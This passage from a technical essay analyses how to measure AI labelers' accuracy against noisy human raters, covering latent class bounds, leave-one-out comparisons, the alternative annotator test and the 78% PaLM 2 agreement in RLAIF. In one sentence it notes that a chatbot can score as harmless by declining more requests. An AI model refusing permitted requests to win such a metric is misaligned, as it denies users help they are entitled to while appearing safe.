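*A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that this is a general problem for medical tests. A model with the wrong kind of dependence between tests can give biased estimates of sensitivity, specificity and the share of people who are ill. With only a few tests, measures of fit may not distinguish the right model from the wrong one. *Latent Class Analysis*, a discussion of studies of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, says that two common forms of dependence are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten tests or fewer. A better fit from an Ising model than from Dawid-Skene is therefore good evidence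 against independence, but weak evidence that the Ising model's accuracy estimates are right.

### Bounds from outside calibration

Chen and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about how AI models' errors are related, the models' answers alone can't narrow down how common a label truly is. The answers might be unrelated to the truth, in which case any true share from 0 to 100% fits them equally well. Assuming that toxic responses get at least as many "toxic" votes as harmless ones doesn't help, because the numbers could still be equal.

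A sample with trusted labels makes useful bounds possible. If it shows that an AI model's sensitivity and specificity are at least certain values, then

(share flagged + specificity − 1) / specificity ≤ true share ≤ share flagged / sensitivity

GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses in the toxicity data, with a sensitivity of 79.5% and a specificity of 87.1%. The true share of toxic responses must then be between 50% and 71%, a range that includes the experts' 65%. Allowing for sampling error in the sensitivity and specificity widens the range to between 47% and 74%. It also helps to record which AI model gave which answer, because the first range would have been 35% to 73% if the analyst had kept only the number of models that flagged each response.

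When the responses in each pair are named A and B at random, the analyst doesn't need these bounds to know that A is better about half the time. But the bounds also apply to the AI labeler's accuracy if *c* replaces the share flagged, as in the Rogan-Gladen correction. Sensitivity is then the rater's accuracy on pairs the AI labeler gets right, and specificity is the rater's accuracy on pairs the AI labeler gets wrong.

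Suppose the AI labeler agrees with the raters on 80% of items (*c* = 80%), and a trusted sample shows that the raters are right on 90% of the items the AI labels correctly and 60% of the items it gets wrong. The Rogan-Gladen formula then gives an AI accuracy of 80%. Using the raters' overall accuracy of 84% and assuming their errors are independent of the AI's would give 94%. If the 90% and 60% are only minimum values, the AI's accuracy is between 67% and 89%.

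### Checking for shared mistakes

Comparing observed agreement with the agreement a fitted model predicts is a natural first check, but three-way agreement can be misleading here. With two possible labels, the share of pairs on which three labelers all agree is always

(sum of the three pairwise agreement rates − 1) / 2

If the three possible pairs of labelers agree on 70%, 74% and 78% of comparisons, all three labelers must agree on 61%, whether or not their errors are independent, so any model that matches the pairwise rates will also match this figure. If A and B have fixed meanings and there are at least four labelers, comparing the shares of unanimous A's and unanimous B's separately is more useful.

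Four labelers also make a check possible when the names are random. As before, let *r* be 2 × agreement − 1. If errors are independent and each labeler is equally accurate on every pair, then

*r*₁₂ × *r*₃₄ = *r*₁₃ × *r*₂₄

Suppose labelers 1 and 2 are raters, labelers 3 and 4 are AI models, and all four are 80% accurate. If their errors are independent, both products are 0.13. If the AI models share mistakes and agree with each other on 80% of pairs instead of 68%, the left side rises to 0.22. But the products stay equal if all four labelers share mistakes to the same degree. If a fourth such labeler were added to the shared-bias example above, the only clue would be that 2–2 splits make up 5.4% of pairs instead of 4.9%. Detecting that difference would take several thousand pairs.

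Leaving out one labeler at a time can show whether the result depends on any single labeler. The analyst can also fit two statistical models that assume different kinds of dependence and report both estimates of *q*. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends using knowledge of how the tests work to decide in advance which ones may be dependent. For preference labels, this might mean allowing for dependence between AI judges from the same developer.

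Showing raters and AI judges the same content at two lengths would reveal whether both favor longer text. Consistency checks can also find mistakes without trusted labels. If a judge prefers a different response when the order changes, one of its two judgments must be wrong. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that these checks miss shared errors that are consistent.

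The most direct check is to have trusted experts label a random sample that includes pairs on which the rater and the AI labeler agree. Checking only the disagreements would miss every shared mistake. Suppose the rater's accuracy, *p*, is 85%, the rater and the AI agree on 80% of pairs (*c*), and the experts find that both are wrong on 10 of 200 randomly chosen pairs where they agree. Then *u*, the share of all pairs that both get wrong, is about 4%, and the AI labeler's accuracy is about 87%, with a margin of error of about 5 points if *p* is exact. In a follow-up to Albert and Dodd's warning, which the National Institutes of Health summarizes, having trusted results for even a small percentage of cases kept the estimated error rates from depending much on the assumed form of dependence.

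## Pairs on which human raters are split

Trusted experts can settle a disputed pair only if one response is better. Some pairs have a better response that is hard to identify, such as when one summary contains an error that takes careful reading to find. Others are ties between two equally good summaries. In a third group, the better response depends on the reader, because one person wants a short answer and another a full one. Votes alone can't distinguish these cases. The road-trip pair that divided OpenAI's raters 11 to 11 could be any of the three, and an item response model would estimate a tiny gap in quality whichever it was.

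### Agreement on clear and disputed items

Elangovan and colleagues tested AI judges on items where people agree and on items where they don't. In two of their datasets, SNLI and MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most of these items have five human labels. Claude 3 Sonnet labeled each item 20 times, and the researchers compared its most common answer with the majority human label. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for one of MNLI's two test sets.

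| Human labels | Share of items | Raters with each other | AI with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five the same | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four the same | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer the same | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over the whole set, the AI judge seems to agree with people slightly more than people agree with one another. Its agreement appears much higher than theirs on disputed items and much lower on unanimous ones. Results were broadly similar on SNLI and the SummEval news summaries. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy human labels create the illusion that AI judges approximate the human majority.

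A simulation with two human labels for each item and a third labeler that answers at random shows how the illusion arises. When two raters disagree on a choice between A and B, their agreement is zero, but the random labeler still matches each of them half the time. If the raters disagree on 70% of pairs, they agree with each other on 30%, while the random labeler matches each rater on 50%. If they disagree on only 20% of pairs, human agreement is 80% and the random labeler's is still 50%.

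MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions on which people compared chatbots' responses, is closer to the summary data because its labels are preferences, but its samples are small. The next table shows how often GPT-4, as judge, matched the human majority on comparisons with at least three human labels. Ties were allowed.

| Models compared | Raters unanimous | 60–79% of raters agreed |
|---|---|---|
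| Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5 | 22 of 26 | 12 of 18 |
| Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 | 8 of 14 | 16 of 21 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 10 of 11 | 11 of 20 |

In the right-hand column, alpha was between −0.04 and 0.08 among the raters and between 0.24 and 0.58 for GPT-4, so the AI judge again seems better than people on disputed comparisons. On unanimous comparisons, GPT-4's alpha ranged from −0.05 to 0.64. The −0.05 is for the group where GPT-4 matched the raters on 22 of 26 comparisons. Raters preferred GPT-3.5 in 24 of those 26, which leaves almost no room for agreement above chance. The raw counts are easier to interpret, but in a group of 14 comparisons, 8 matches are compatible with a true match rate from about 30% to 80%.

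### How sorting by agreement biases the comparison

The human agreement figures in the MNLI table mostly result from how the items were sorted. Agreement is perfect in the unanimous group because the analyst put only unanimous items there. When four of five labels match, six of the ten pairs of raters agree, which makes alpha about 0.4 if the three labels are roughly equally common. The actual value is 0.39 in SNLI and both MNLI test sets.

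Unanimity doesn't prove that a pair is clear, either. Suppose three raters label 1,600 pairs. On 800 of them, all three pick the same response, and on the other 800, each rater tosses a coin. Three coin tosses all match a quarter of the time, so about 200 of the coin-flip pairs end up in the unanimous group with the 800 clear ones.

| | Unanimous (1,000 pairs) | Split 2–1 (600 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
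| The three raters with each other | 100% | 33% |
| A fourth rater with their majority | 90% | 50% |
| Best possible labeler with their majority | 90% | 50% |

The best possible labeler looks 10 points worse than people on the unanimous pairs and 17 points better on the split ones. The MNLI results follow this pattern, and a fourth human rater would produce it too.

To compare the AI labeler fairly with a person, the analyst needs a rater whose labels were not used to sort the items. The analyst therefore leaves out one rater, sorts the items by the other raters' labels, and scores both the AI labeler and the left-out rater against those labels. The published MNLI figures are detailed enough to do this. If one of the five raters is left out at random, the other four are unanimous on 63% of items. These are the 58% where all five agree and a fifth of the 25% with a single dissenter. The left-out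 rater agrees with the other four on 58 of those 63 percentage points, or 92% of the time. The AI matched the majority on 89% of the items where all five agree and on 78% of those with one dissenter, so it matches the four unanimous raters 88% of the time. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

| Dataset | Other four raters | Left-out rater matches them | AI matches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Unanimous | 92% | 88% |
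| MNLI | Split 3–1 | 76% | 74% |
| SNLI | Unanimous | 91% | 80% |
| SNLI | Split 3–1 | 79% | 73% |

The AI's lead on disputed items disappears, and its shortfall on unanimous items shrinks from 11 points to 4 on MNLI and from 20 to 11 on SNLI. (When the other four raters split evenly, there is no majority to match.) So Elangovan and colleagues were right that overall agreement can hide an AI judge's errors on clear items, but their comparison exaggerates the problem.

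He and colleagues applied several versions of this check to AI judges of software. In one dataset, six people scored 400 commit messages, which are programmers' descriptions of changes to their code. One criterion was how well the message explained the reason for the change. On the half of the messages where the raters' scores differed most, GPT-4's alpha with the median score was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among the raters. But a left-out rater reached 0.57 with the median of the other five, and GPT-4's lead of 0.06 was not statistically significant. The lead fell to 0.03 when three raters sorted the messages and the other three supplied the scores.

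The same study shows how much selecting for unanimity inflates human agreement. Human alpha on the messages with the most agreement was 1.00 when the sorting used all six raters' ratings. When the sorting excluded the left-out rater's ratings, it fell to 0.76 for explaining the reason and 0.93 for describing the change. GPT-4 was still significantly below those levels. On the disputed code summaries discussed earlier, GPT-4-turbo's apparent lead was smaller than that of a person in its place, at 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python under the same sorting rule.

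Newer models didn't consistently do better than the older judges. On the disputed commit messages, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.50 and 0.56, below the left-out rater's 0.57. Each beat the older judge in at most four of the study's nine comparisons. The test is somewhat harsh on the newer models, because each older judge was the best of several in its original study and the newer models used prompts written for the older ones.

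### The alternative annotator test

A developer who wants to know whether an AI labeler can take a rater's place doesn't have to sort the pairs at all. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the AI with each rater in turn. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater. On each item, score the left-out rater by the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label, and score the AI labeler in the same way.
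2. Find the share of items on which the AI's score is at least as high as the left-out rater's, and the share on which the left-out rater's score is at least as high as the AI's.
3. Subtract a margin from the rater's share, because people cost more. The AI wins against this rater if its own share is significantly higher than what is left.
4. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of them.

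Suppose three people label 100 pairs and the analyst leaves out rater 1 to compare that rater with the AI. The other two raters disagree on 30 pairs. The AI and rater 1 each match one of the two on those pairs, whichever response they choose, so all 30 are draws. On the remaining 70 pairs, the AI and rater 1 give the same label 50 times, and these are also draws. On the last 20 pairs, rater 1 agrees with the other two raters 12 times and the AI agrees with them 8 times. The AI is therefore at least as good as rater 1 on 88 pairs, and rater 1 is at least as good as the AI on 92.

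The result depends on the margin, which Calderon and colleagues set at 20 points for experts and 10 for crowd workers. With a 20-point margin, the AI has to beat 72% and wins easily. With a 10-point margin, it has to beat 82%, and its 6-point lead is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it doesn't win. Because of the margin, an AI labeler can pass the test while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

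In a test of six models from 2024 on ten datasets, at least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, where GPT-4o matched the majority of the three experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 66% of the time, yet it didn't win against any of them. Each expert had labeled only 82 comparisons on average, so the small sample may explain this result as much as the model's ability does. On SummEval, no model passed at first, but two passed on average in smaller samples when the prompt included four examples with human scores.

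Disputed pairs can make the test either harder or easier for an AI labeler to pass. Calderon and colleagues warn that the AI is less likely to pass when raters are inconsistent, because it is harder to tell whether the AI or a human rater agrees better with the other raters. But inconsistent raters also set a low standard. If three raters and an AI all labeled 100 pairs at random, the AI would usually pass a test that allowed it a 20-point margin, since it would be no worse than any of the raters.

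*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to datasets in which different people label different items. It tests whether agreement within a panel stays about as high when an AI labeler replaces some of the human labels. The paper advises reporting human agreement alongside the result, because a pass means little when that agreement is very low. It also notes that the test can't detect mistakes the AI shares with the raters. The original test can't either, since its ideal labeler always gives the majority's answer. Passing shows that an AI labeler agrees with a group of raters about as well as they agree with each other, which is weaker than showing that it is accurate.

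### Ties and pairs with more than one acceptable answer

All these comparisons assume that raters choose the response they think is better, but a rater who must choose between two responses may think either choice is reasonable. Suppose 40% of raters think only A is a reasonable choice, 30% think only B is, and 30% would accept either. If those in the last group choose at random, A wins 55% to 45%. If they all choose the longer response and B is longer, B wins 60% to 40%, even though nobody's opinion of the responses has changed.

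Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this condition rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They compare forced choice, in which a rater picks one answer, with response sets, in which a rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply. They prove that forced choices can't reveal the response sets unless the available answers cover every possible set. A 55–45 split could come from the raters in the example, or from a group in which 55% accept only A and 45% accept only B.

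One argument for response sets is that they leave the final decision to whoever uses the labels. If a comment is toxic on one reasonable reading of the rules and harmless on another, a cautious moderator may want to block it. Under forced choice, each rater or AI judge has already settled the question according to their own habits.

To see whether this affects the choice of AI judge, the researchers used 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. Eight commercial models answered each question ten times as a forced choice and ten times as a response set. The human labels were all forced choices, so they had to simulate human response sets. They assumed a fixed chance that a rater who picked the negative answer, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one, and repeated the analysis with different values for that chance. The AI models' answers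 suggested a plausible range. For fluency, for instance, the estimates ran from 0.10 to 0.53, depending on the model.

On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh of eight models when Guerdan and colleagues compared forced choices. When they compared response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about what to block were 30% less consistent with the simulated human decisions. In the final version of the paper, which covers nine models, they report that standard methods could select a judge up to 31% worse than the one their approach selects.

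When only forced choices are available, a different measure of agreement can help. Measures that use only the most popular answer, such as the match rate, did worst. A measure that compares the full distributions of answers selected judges almost as good as those chosen using response sets, as long as raters had no more than about a 20–30% chance of accepting the answer they didn't pick. When the chance was higher, it helped to collect both forced choices and response sets on 100 items to estimate how people turn response sets into forced choices. Selecting judges with this estimate worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

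These results show that the best judge could change, but they don't measure how often it would, because nobody asked the human raters which answers they would have accepted. The simulation also gives every item in a task the same chance of having a second acceptable answer, so it treats an obvious insult as just as open to interpretation as a borderline joke.

For preference labels, the simplest remedy that Guerdan and colleagues recommend is a clearly defined tie option. The instructions should specify when to use it, such as when either response could reasonably count as better. Otherwise some raters will also use it for pairs they find difficult, and the analyst will again be unable to tell a tie from a hard pair.

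Ties also affect the accuracy estimates from earlier sections. Suppose 20% of pairs are true ties, on which everyone guesses. On the rest, raters are 90% accurate and the AI labeler is 95% accurate, with independent errors. Two raters then agree on 75.6% of all pairs, and the AI labeler agrees with a rater on 78.8%. From these rates, the two-equation correction gives the AI labeler an accuracy of 90%. This is lower than its 95% accuracy on the pairs that have a right answer, and higher than the 86% that would result from counting half of its guesses on ties as correct. If a tie option identifies the true ties, the analyst can remove them before applying the correction and report their share separately.

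### A single true label or a distribution of answers

An analyst can measure how closely the AI labeler reproduces the whole distribution of human answers, instead of removing disputed pairs or forcing a single answer onto them. Elangovan and colleagues argue for this when a question depends on people's perceptions, because variation is then part of the answer. For example, an even split between two models' responses may show that the responses are about equally good.

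One measure groups items by the most common human answer, or by the median for scores, and compares all the human answers in each group with all the AI's answers. For the coherence of news summaries, this kind of comparison revealed a problem that was not visible in a single coefficient. Mistral Large never gave a score of 1 and almost never gave a 5, although the experts' median score was 5 on more than 24% of the summaries.

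Similar overall preference shares don't guarantee similar labels on individual pairs, as Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge. People preferred GPT-4 in 53% of the 38 MT-Bench comparisons between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Claude 3 Sonnet, as the judge, preferred it in 45%, and the GPT-4 judge preferred it in 74%. Claude's share was much closer to the human share, but Claude matched the human majority on only 50% of the comparisons, while the GPT-4 judge matched it on 61%.

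A labeler that always gives the more popular answer matches a randomly chosen rater more often than one that varies its answers as people do, so reproducing human variation can lower agreement with people. AI labelers usually give the same answer when asked again. On the MNLI items that divided people most, alpha was 0.93 between repeated answers from Claude and 0.04 between human raters. Asking an AI labeler the same question many times is therefore a poor way to estimate how divided people would be.

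Estimating a distribution also takes more human labels than most datasets have. Three raters drawn from a population split 70–30 will all agree 37% of the time, so a pair with three matching labels could easily be one that many people disagree on. Pooling similar pairs, as Elangovan and colleagues do, reduces this problem but loses information about each pair.

Whether to keep the split or assign a single label depends on what the true label means. If it means the preference of a population, the split is useful, because a single label makes a narrow majority look the same as a unanimous one. If it means the response that better meets a written standard, a single label is more suitable, because people who missed a factual error made a mistake and don't represent a second valid view. Pairs on which the standard favors neither response can be labeled as ties. He and colleagues recommend keeping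 human review for disputed items. This helps with hard pairs, where a careful reviewer can find the error, but when people disagree because their tastes differ, the reviewer only adds one more vote.

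## Reading the 78% agreement reported for AI labels of Reddit summaries

When Lee and colleagues had Google's PaLM 2 L label pairs of Reddit summaries, it chose the same summary as the human rater 78.0% of the time. They compared this with a human agreement rate of 73–77% from OpenAI's paper and concluded that the model "performs well in absolute terms". Because the two rates don't come from the same pairs, they don't show that PaLM 2 L is slightly ahead of a typical rater.

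### How PaLM 2 labeled the summaries

The researchers gave PaLM 2 a description of a good summary, had it explain which of two summaries was better, and added that explanation to the prompt before it chose. The description covered coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, in nearly the same words OpenAI gave its raters for scoring single summaries. When OpenAI's raters chose between two summaries, they had a different list that also included conciseness and style. Some of the mismatches between the AI and human labels may therefore come from different instructions.

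The test set had between 3,000 and 4,000 pairs, which gives the 78.0% a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points. Lee and colleagues tried 11 prompts on these pairs. The 78.0% came from the best one, so it is probably a little high, but the second-best reached 77.5%. Asking only which summary was better gave 76.1%, and adding eight worked examples to the detailed description gave the lowest figure, 69.8%. Averaging over 16 different explanations for each pair lowered agreement to between 72.8% and 76.2%.

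Smaller versions of PaLM 2 matched the raters less often. They were also more likely to choose the summary in the same position after the researchers swapped the two.

| Labeler | Agreement with raters | Chose the same position in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% |

Averaging the two orders stops position from deciding the label, but when a model's choice changes with the order, the averaged label may be close to random. If all such labels were coin flips, the three models would have matched raters on about 84%, 80% and 79% of their remaining pairs. Most of the smallest model's deficit would then come from position bias rather than worse judgment of summaries, although the remaining pairs were probably the easier ones for each model.

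### Confident labels and unfiltered human rates

Lee and colleagues kept only pairs that the rater had marked 1, 2, 8 or 9 on OpenAI's 9-point scale, where both ends mean high confidence. The human agreement rates of 73–77% come from Stiennon and colleagues, who didn't filter by confidence. The 77% is how often raters agreed with researchers, not with each other.

Lee and colleagues sampled 15% of a training set of about 93,000 comparisons, or roughly 14,000, and the filter reduced these to 3,000 to 4,000. Some of the comparisons it removed may have lacked a confidence rating, since the training data don't always include one.

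Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, show how much label confidence matters in this dataset. They trained reward models on OpenAI's labels and tested them on separate pairs whose labels all have confidence ratings. The table gives results for their largest model.

| Rater's confidence | Ratings | Reward model's agreement with the rater |
|---|---|---|
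| Highest | 1 and 9 | 79.5% and 76.5% |
| High | 2 and 8 | 71.8% and 70.4% |
| Low | 3 and 7 | 67.4% and 65.5% |
| Lowest | 4 and 6 | 58.9% and 58.1% |
| All | | 68.9% |

(Huang and colleagues are puzzled by the high figure for a rating of 1, which they read as very low confidence. It makes sense once both ends of the scale mean high confidence.)

The four ratings that Lee and colleagues kept average about 74.6%, nearly six points above the overall figure. If the filter raised PaLM 2 L's agreement by the same amount, the model would match about 72% of unfiltered labels, which is also how often OpenAI's raters matched one another. This is a rough guess, because agreement may vary with confidence differently for a model trained on these raters' labels than for one that wasn't, and the two sets of pairs have different mixes of summaries.

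OpenAI's own filter provides a second clue. Lee and colleagues say they followed OpenAI's procedure, but Stiennon and colleagues set a separate confidence threshold for each rater, chosen so that labels above it would agree with the researchers 80% of the time on average. PaLM 2 L's 78% is slightly below that target. The target was for a somewhat different set of labels, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but 80% is a better benchmark for the 78% than 73–77% is. Both clues suggest that PaLM 2 L was about as accurate as a typical rater.

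### From 78% agreement to accuracy

Each pair in OpenAI's data has an intended true label. Stiennon and colleagues define the task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", so the correct choice is the one OpenAI's researchers would make after careful thought. Lee and colleagues didn't compare PaLM 2's labels with those researchers' own, so we have to assume an accuracy for the confident human labels. The second column below uses the correction for independent errors, and the third doesn't assume independence.

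| Accuracy of the confident labels | AI labeler's accuracy if errors are independent | Possible range otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 92% | 61–95% |
| 87% | 88% | 65–91% |
| 89% | 86% | 67–89% |
| 95% | 81% | 73–83% |

The raters agreed on 72% of ordinary pairs, which implies an accuracy of about 83%. Their accuracy was probably higher on labels they were confident about. OpenAI's target of 80% agreement for confident labels corresponds to an accuracy of 89%. For 95% of the labels to be right, two equally accurate people would have to agree on about 90% of the filtered pairs. OpenAI's researchers agreed on only about 80% of the easiest pairs unless they had discussed them.

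If errors are independent, plausible estimates of the AI labels' true accuracy run from the low 80s to the low 90s, in percent. Sampling error adds only about two points either way. The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the human labels, and labeling more pairs with PaLM 2 would not reduce it.

The AI labeler is more accurate than the raters only if the raters' accuracy on these pairs is below about 87%. An observable test is whether a second rater would match the confident labels less than 78% of the time. This test is also safer because it doesn't assume that the second rater is as reliable as the confident first one. Neither paper reports this match rate, but it may be possible to calculate it from OpenAI's data. Some questions went to more than one rater, so some of the filtered pairs should have a second label.

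In the last column, the bottom of each range is the case where PaLM 2 L repeats all of the raters' mistakes, and the top is the case where it repeats none. The pairs differ in difficulty, which tends to make the estimates in the middle column too high.

Xu and colleagues' test for whether a model is more accurate than people needs weaker assumptions, and PaLM 2 L doesn't pass it. To pass, the lower bound on the model's accuracy must exceed the upper bound on a rater's. PaLM 2 L's lower bound is its 78% agreement, while 73% agreement between raters means a rater's accuracy could be as high as √0.73, or 85%. The tighter human bound for two possible labels is still 84%. With that tighter bound, PaLM 2 L would pass only if raters agreed on less than 66% of the filtered pairs, which is very unlikely for pairs chosen because someone found them clear.

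The comparison between the three sizes of PaLM 2 is more reliable, since all three labeled the same pairs. If the human labels are 89% accurate, the models' accuracies are about 86%, 81% and 66%. A different human accuracy would change these numbers but not their order, as long as each model's errors are independent of the raters'.

### What training on the labels adds

Lee and colleagues also used the labels to train summarizers. Their baseline was a small model that had learned to imitate human-written summaries. They trained one version of it with a reward model based on PaLM 2 L's labels and another with a reward model based on the original human labels. To compare the results, three people ranked each set of summaries, without ties.

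The trained models wrote longer summaries than the baseline, averaging 164 characters when trained with AI labels and 161 with human labels, compared with 132 for the baseline. The last column shows estimated win rates if the summaries had been equally long.

| Comparison | Win rate | At equal length |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L labels against baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Human labels against baseline | 73% | 61% |
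| PaLM 2 L labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |
| PaLM 2 XS labels against baseline | 68% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 XS scoring directly against baseline | 74% | 65% |

This is good evidence that the AI labels were useful. People liked the summarizer trained on them about as much as the one trained on human labels, and the AI labels cost far less. But it is weak evidence of their accuracy, because much less accurate labels did nearly as well. PaLM 2 XS matched raters on only 62.7% of pairs, yet the summarizer trained on its labels beat the baseline 68% of the time. The difference from the 71% achieved with the better AI labels was not statistically significant, and it disappears at equal length. If labels that are about 66% and 86% accurate give such similar results, a 50–50 result against human labels can't show that the AI labels were as accurate as the human ones.

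A reward model can learn from labels with many errors if the errors are random. Suppose labels favor the better summary 80% of the time, and a random fifth of them are then flipped. The labels still favor the better summary 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so with enough pairs the model can learn which kind of summary is better. Systematic errors don't average out. If a labeler consistently favors longer summaries, a reward model trained on its labels will favor them too.

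The people who judged the summarizers might not have noticed such an error, because they made the same kind of quick comparison as the people who supplied the human labels. The obvious candidate is length, which accounts for more than half of the trained models' lead over the baseline, although Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustment for it is imperfect.

Summaries can also contain small factual errors. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a Reddit user buys a computer for 5,000 kroner and a monitor for about 2,000. The summarizer trained on AI labels output that he bought "a used gaming-PC for 7000kr". They highlight the 7,000 as an important detail that the baseline summary lacks, but it is the price of the computer and monitor together. The summarizer trained on human labels gave both prices correctly. In other cases, Lee and colleagues saw the human-label model invent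 details that the AI-label model didn't. They found no significant difference when people rated 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence, but 70 pairs are too few to rule out a modest one.

One experiment seems to show that agreement matters more than this. Lee and colleagues trained two summarizers on PaLM 2 L's labels, one using labels from the simplest prompt (76.1% agreement) and the other using labels from the best prompt (78.0%). People preferred the second summarizer's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% at equal length. That is a surprisingly large effect for a two-point difference in agreement, given how little the 15-point difference between PaLM 2 L and XS mattered.

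In that experiment, the reward model trained on the 78.0% labels matched held-out human labels 74.2% of the time, and the one trained on the 76.1% labels matched them 77.9% of the time. Yet people preferred the summarizer trained with the first reward model. Win rates also vary between evaluations. The summarizer trained with the best prompt beat the baseline 67% of the time in this experiment and 71% of the time in the main one. Lee and colleagues say that two summarizers aren't enough for a firm conclusion, and that seems right.

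How the developer uses the feedback may matter as much as the labels. The highest win rate in the table came from using PaLM 2 XS, the weakest labeler, to score each new summary from 1 to 10 during training, without a separate reward model.

The strongest sign that AI labels might be better than human ones comes from a different task. Lee and colleagues also trained two chatbots to avoid harmful responses, one using AI labels and the other using human labels. The labels matched only about 72% of the time, yet people judged 88% of the AI-trained chatbot's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the other. If the human labels had been nearly always right, that much disagreement with them should have made the AI-trained chatbot worse. But the result doesn't show that more of the AI labels were correct, because people judged only whether each response was harmless, and a chatbot can do well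 on that by declining more requests.

### AI-feedback validations from 2025 and 2026

More recent work often treats human labels as the truth. For *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), three people judged whether 200 model outputs showed a given reasoning strategy more clearly than a comparison output. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78. AI judges agreed with the human labels 82% of the time, which the paper calls reliable. But with two possible answers, an alpha of 0.78 means people agreed with one another at least 89% of the time, so the AI judges agreed with people noticeably less often than people agreed with each other.

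Like Lee and colleagues, other studies keep only the clearer human labels. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used three-judge AI panels to label pairs of grammar corrections, and kept a pair for training only if the panel was unanimous. Four people then checked 50 kept pairs and 50 discarded ones. Where they reached a consensus, the AI label matched theirs on 77.4% of the kept pairs (apparently 24 of 31) and 57.9% of the discarded ones (apparently 11 of 19). Unanimous labels would be expected to match more often, but with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance. The comparison also leaves out the roughly half of the 100 pairs on which the people reached no consensus, presumably the harder ones.

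*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used a majority vote instead, and found that AI judges agreed with the majority more than individual annotators agreed with each other. Unusually, it warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. It also checked the direction of the remaining disagreements and found that the judge it selected consistently scored completeness one point too low and structure one point too high, which an agreement rate alone would not have shown.

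OpenAI made a better-matched comparison in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tested an automated grader on professional work such as reports and spreadsheets. Experts compared finished pieces of work, taking over an hour per comparison on average. The grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time on the same set of tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as only 5% below human agreement but don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

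*MKA* (2026), another benchmark of professional tasks, borrowed this measure for pass-or-fail judgments. Its AI grader agreed with people 96.2% of the time, which the paper describes as 96.4% of a human "ceiling" of 99.8%. Dividing one rate by the other can make a poor grader look good. A coin toss would reach 70% of human agreement by this measure, compared with 93% for the OpenAI grader.

Converting the rates to accuracies gives a clearer picture. The table applies the two-equation correction to both studies.

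| Study | AI-human agreement | Human-human agreement | AI accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 66% | 71% | 75% | 82% |
| *MKA* | 96.2% | 99.8% | 96% | 99.9% |

In the first row, a five-point gap in agreement becomes a gap of nearly eight points in accuracy, though that estimate is rough because the experts could also declare a tie. In the second row, the correction hardly changes anything. *MKA* uses objective checks, such as whether a calculated value is within a set tolerance, and all three raters agreed on 99.7% of them. When people agree this closely on questions with definite answers, agreement with them is close to accuracy. Preferences between summaries have much less definite answers, and people agree on them much less often. All the estimates in the table assume that the AI doesn't share people's mistakes.

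Some researchers accept that AI labels are biased and try to correct for this during training. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, adapt direct preference optimization, which trains a model by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the labels. On a smaller set of pairs with both human and AI labels, they measure how much the loss changes when one kind of label replaces the other, and subtract the average difference:

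corrected loss = loss on AI-labeled pairs − average of (loss with AI label − loss with human label)

They also give some human-labeled pairs more weight than others if their responses came from a different model. In tests that included summarization, this brought results close to those from training on all available trusted labels. In some of these tests, another model replaced the human raters.

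Xia and colleagues call the human labels accurate, but they define the target as the probability that a person prefers the first response, so a rater who picks the less popular response hasn't made an error, and random variation between raters averages out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise describes AI labels as a proxy for human choice probabilities. If the true label instead depends on a written standard, the correction reproduces whatever people get wrong.

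*ABC-Align* (2026) observes that AI labels are "systematically—not randomly—wrong", so collecting more of them doesn't average the errors away. It says that removing the bias requires an outside anchor. For the mathematics problems in one of its experiments, the anchor can be an answer that software can check. Reddit summaries have no such answer, so the anchor has to come from people, whose own errors then matter.

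He and colleagues deal with those errors most directly, by using a held-out human baseline. GPT-4-turbo scored significantly below that baseline on all three criteria over all the code summaries, for both Java and Python. The equivalent baseline for PaLM 2 L on the Reddit summaries would be a second rater's match rate on the filtered pairs.

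## Planning the human labels and reporting the result

The 78% agreement for PaLM 2 L is hard to interpret mainly because each pair in the test came with only one human label. A developer who plans the human labels in advance can avoid this problem by working in the following order:

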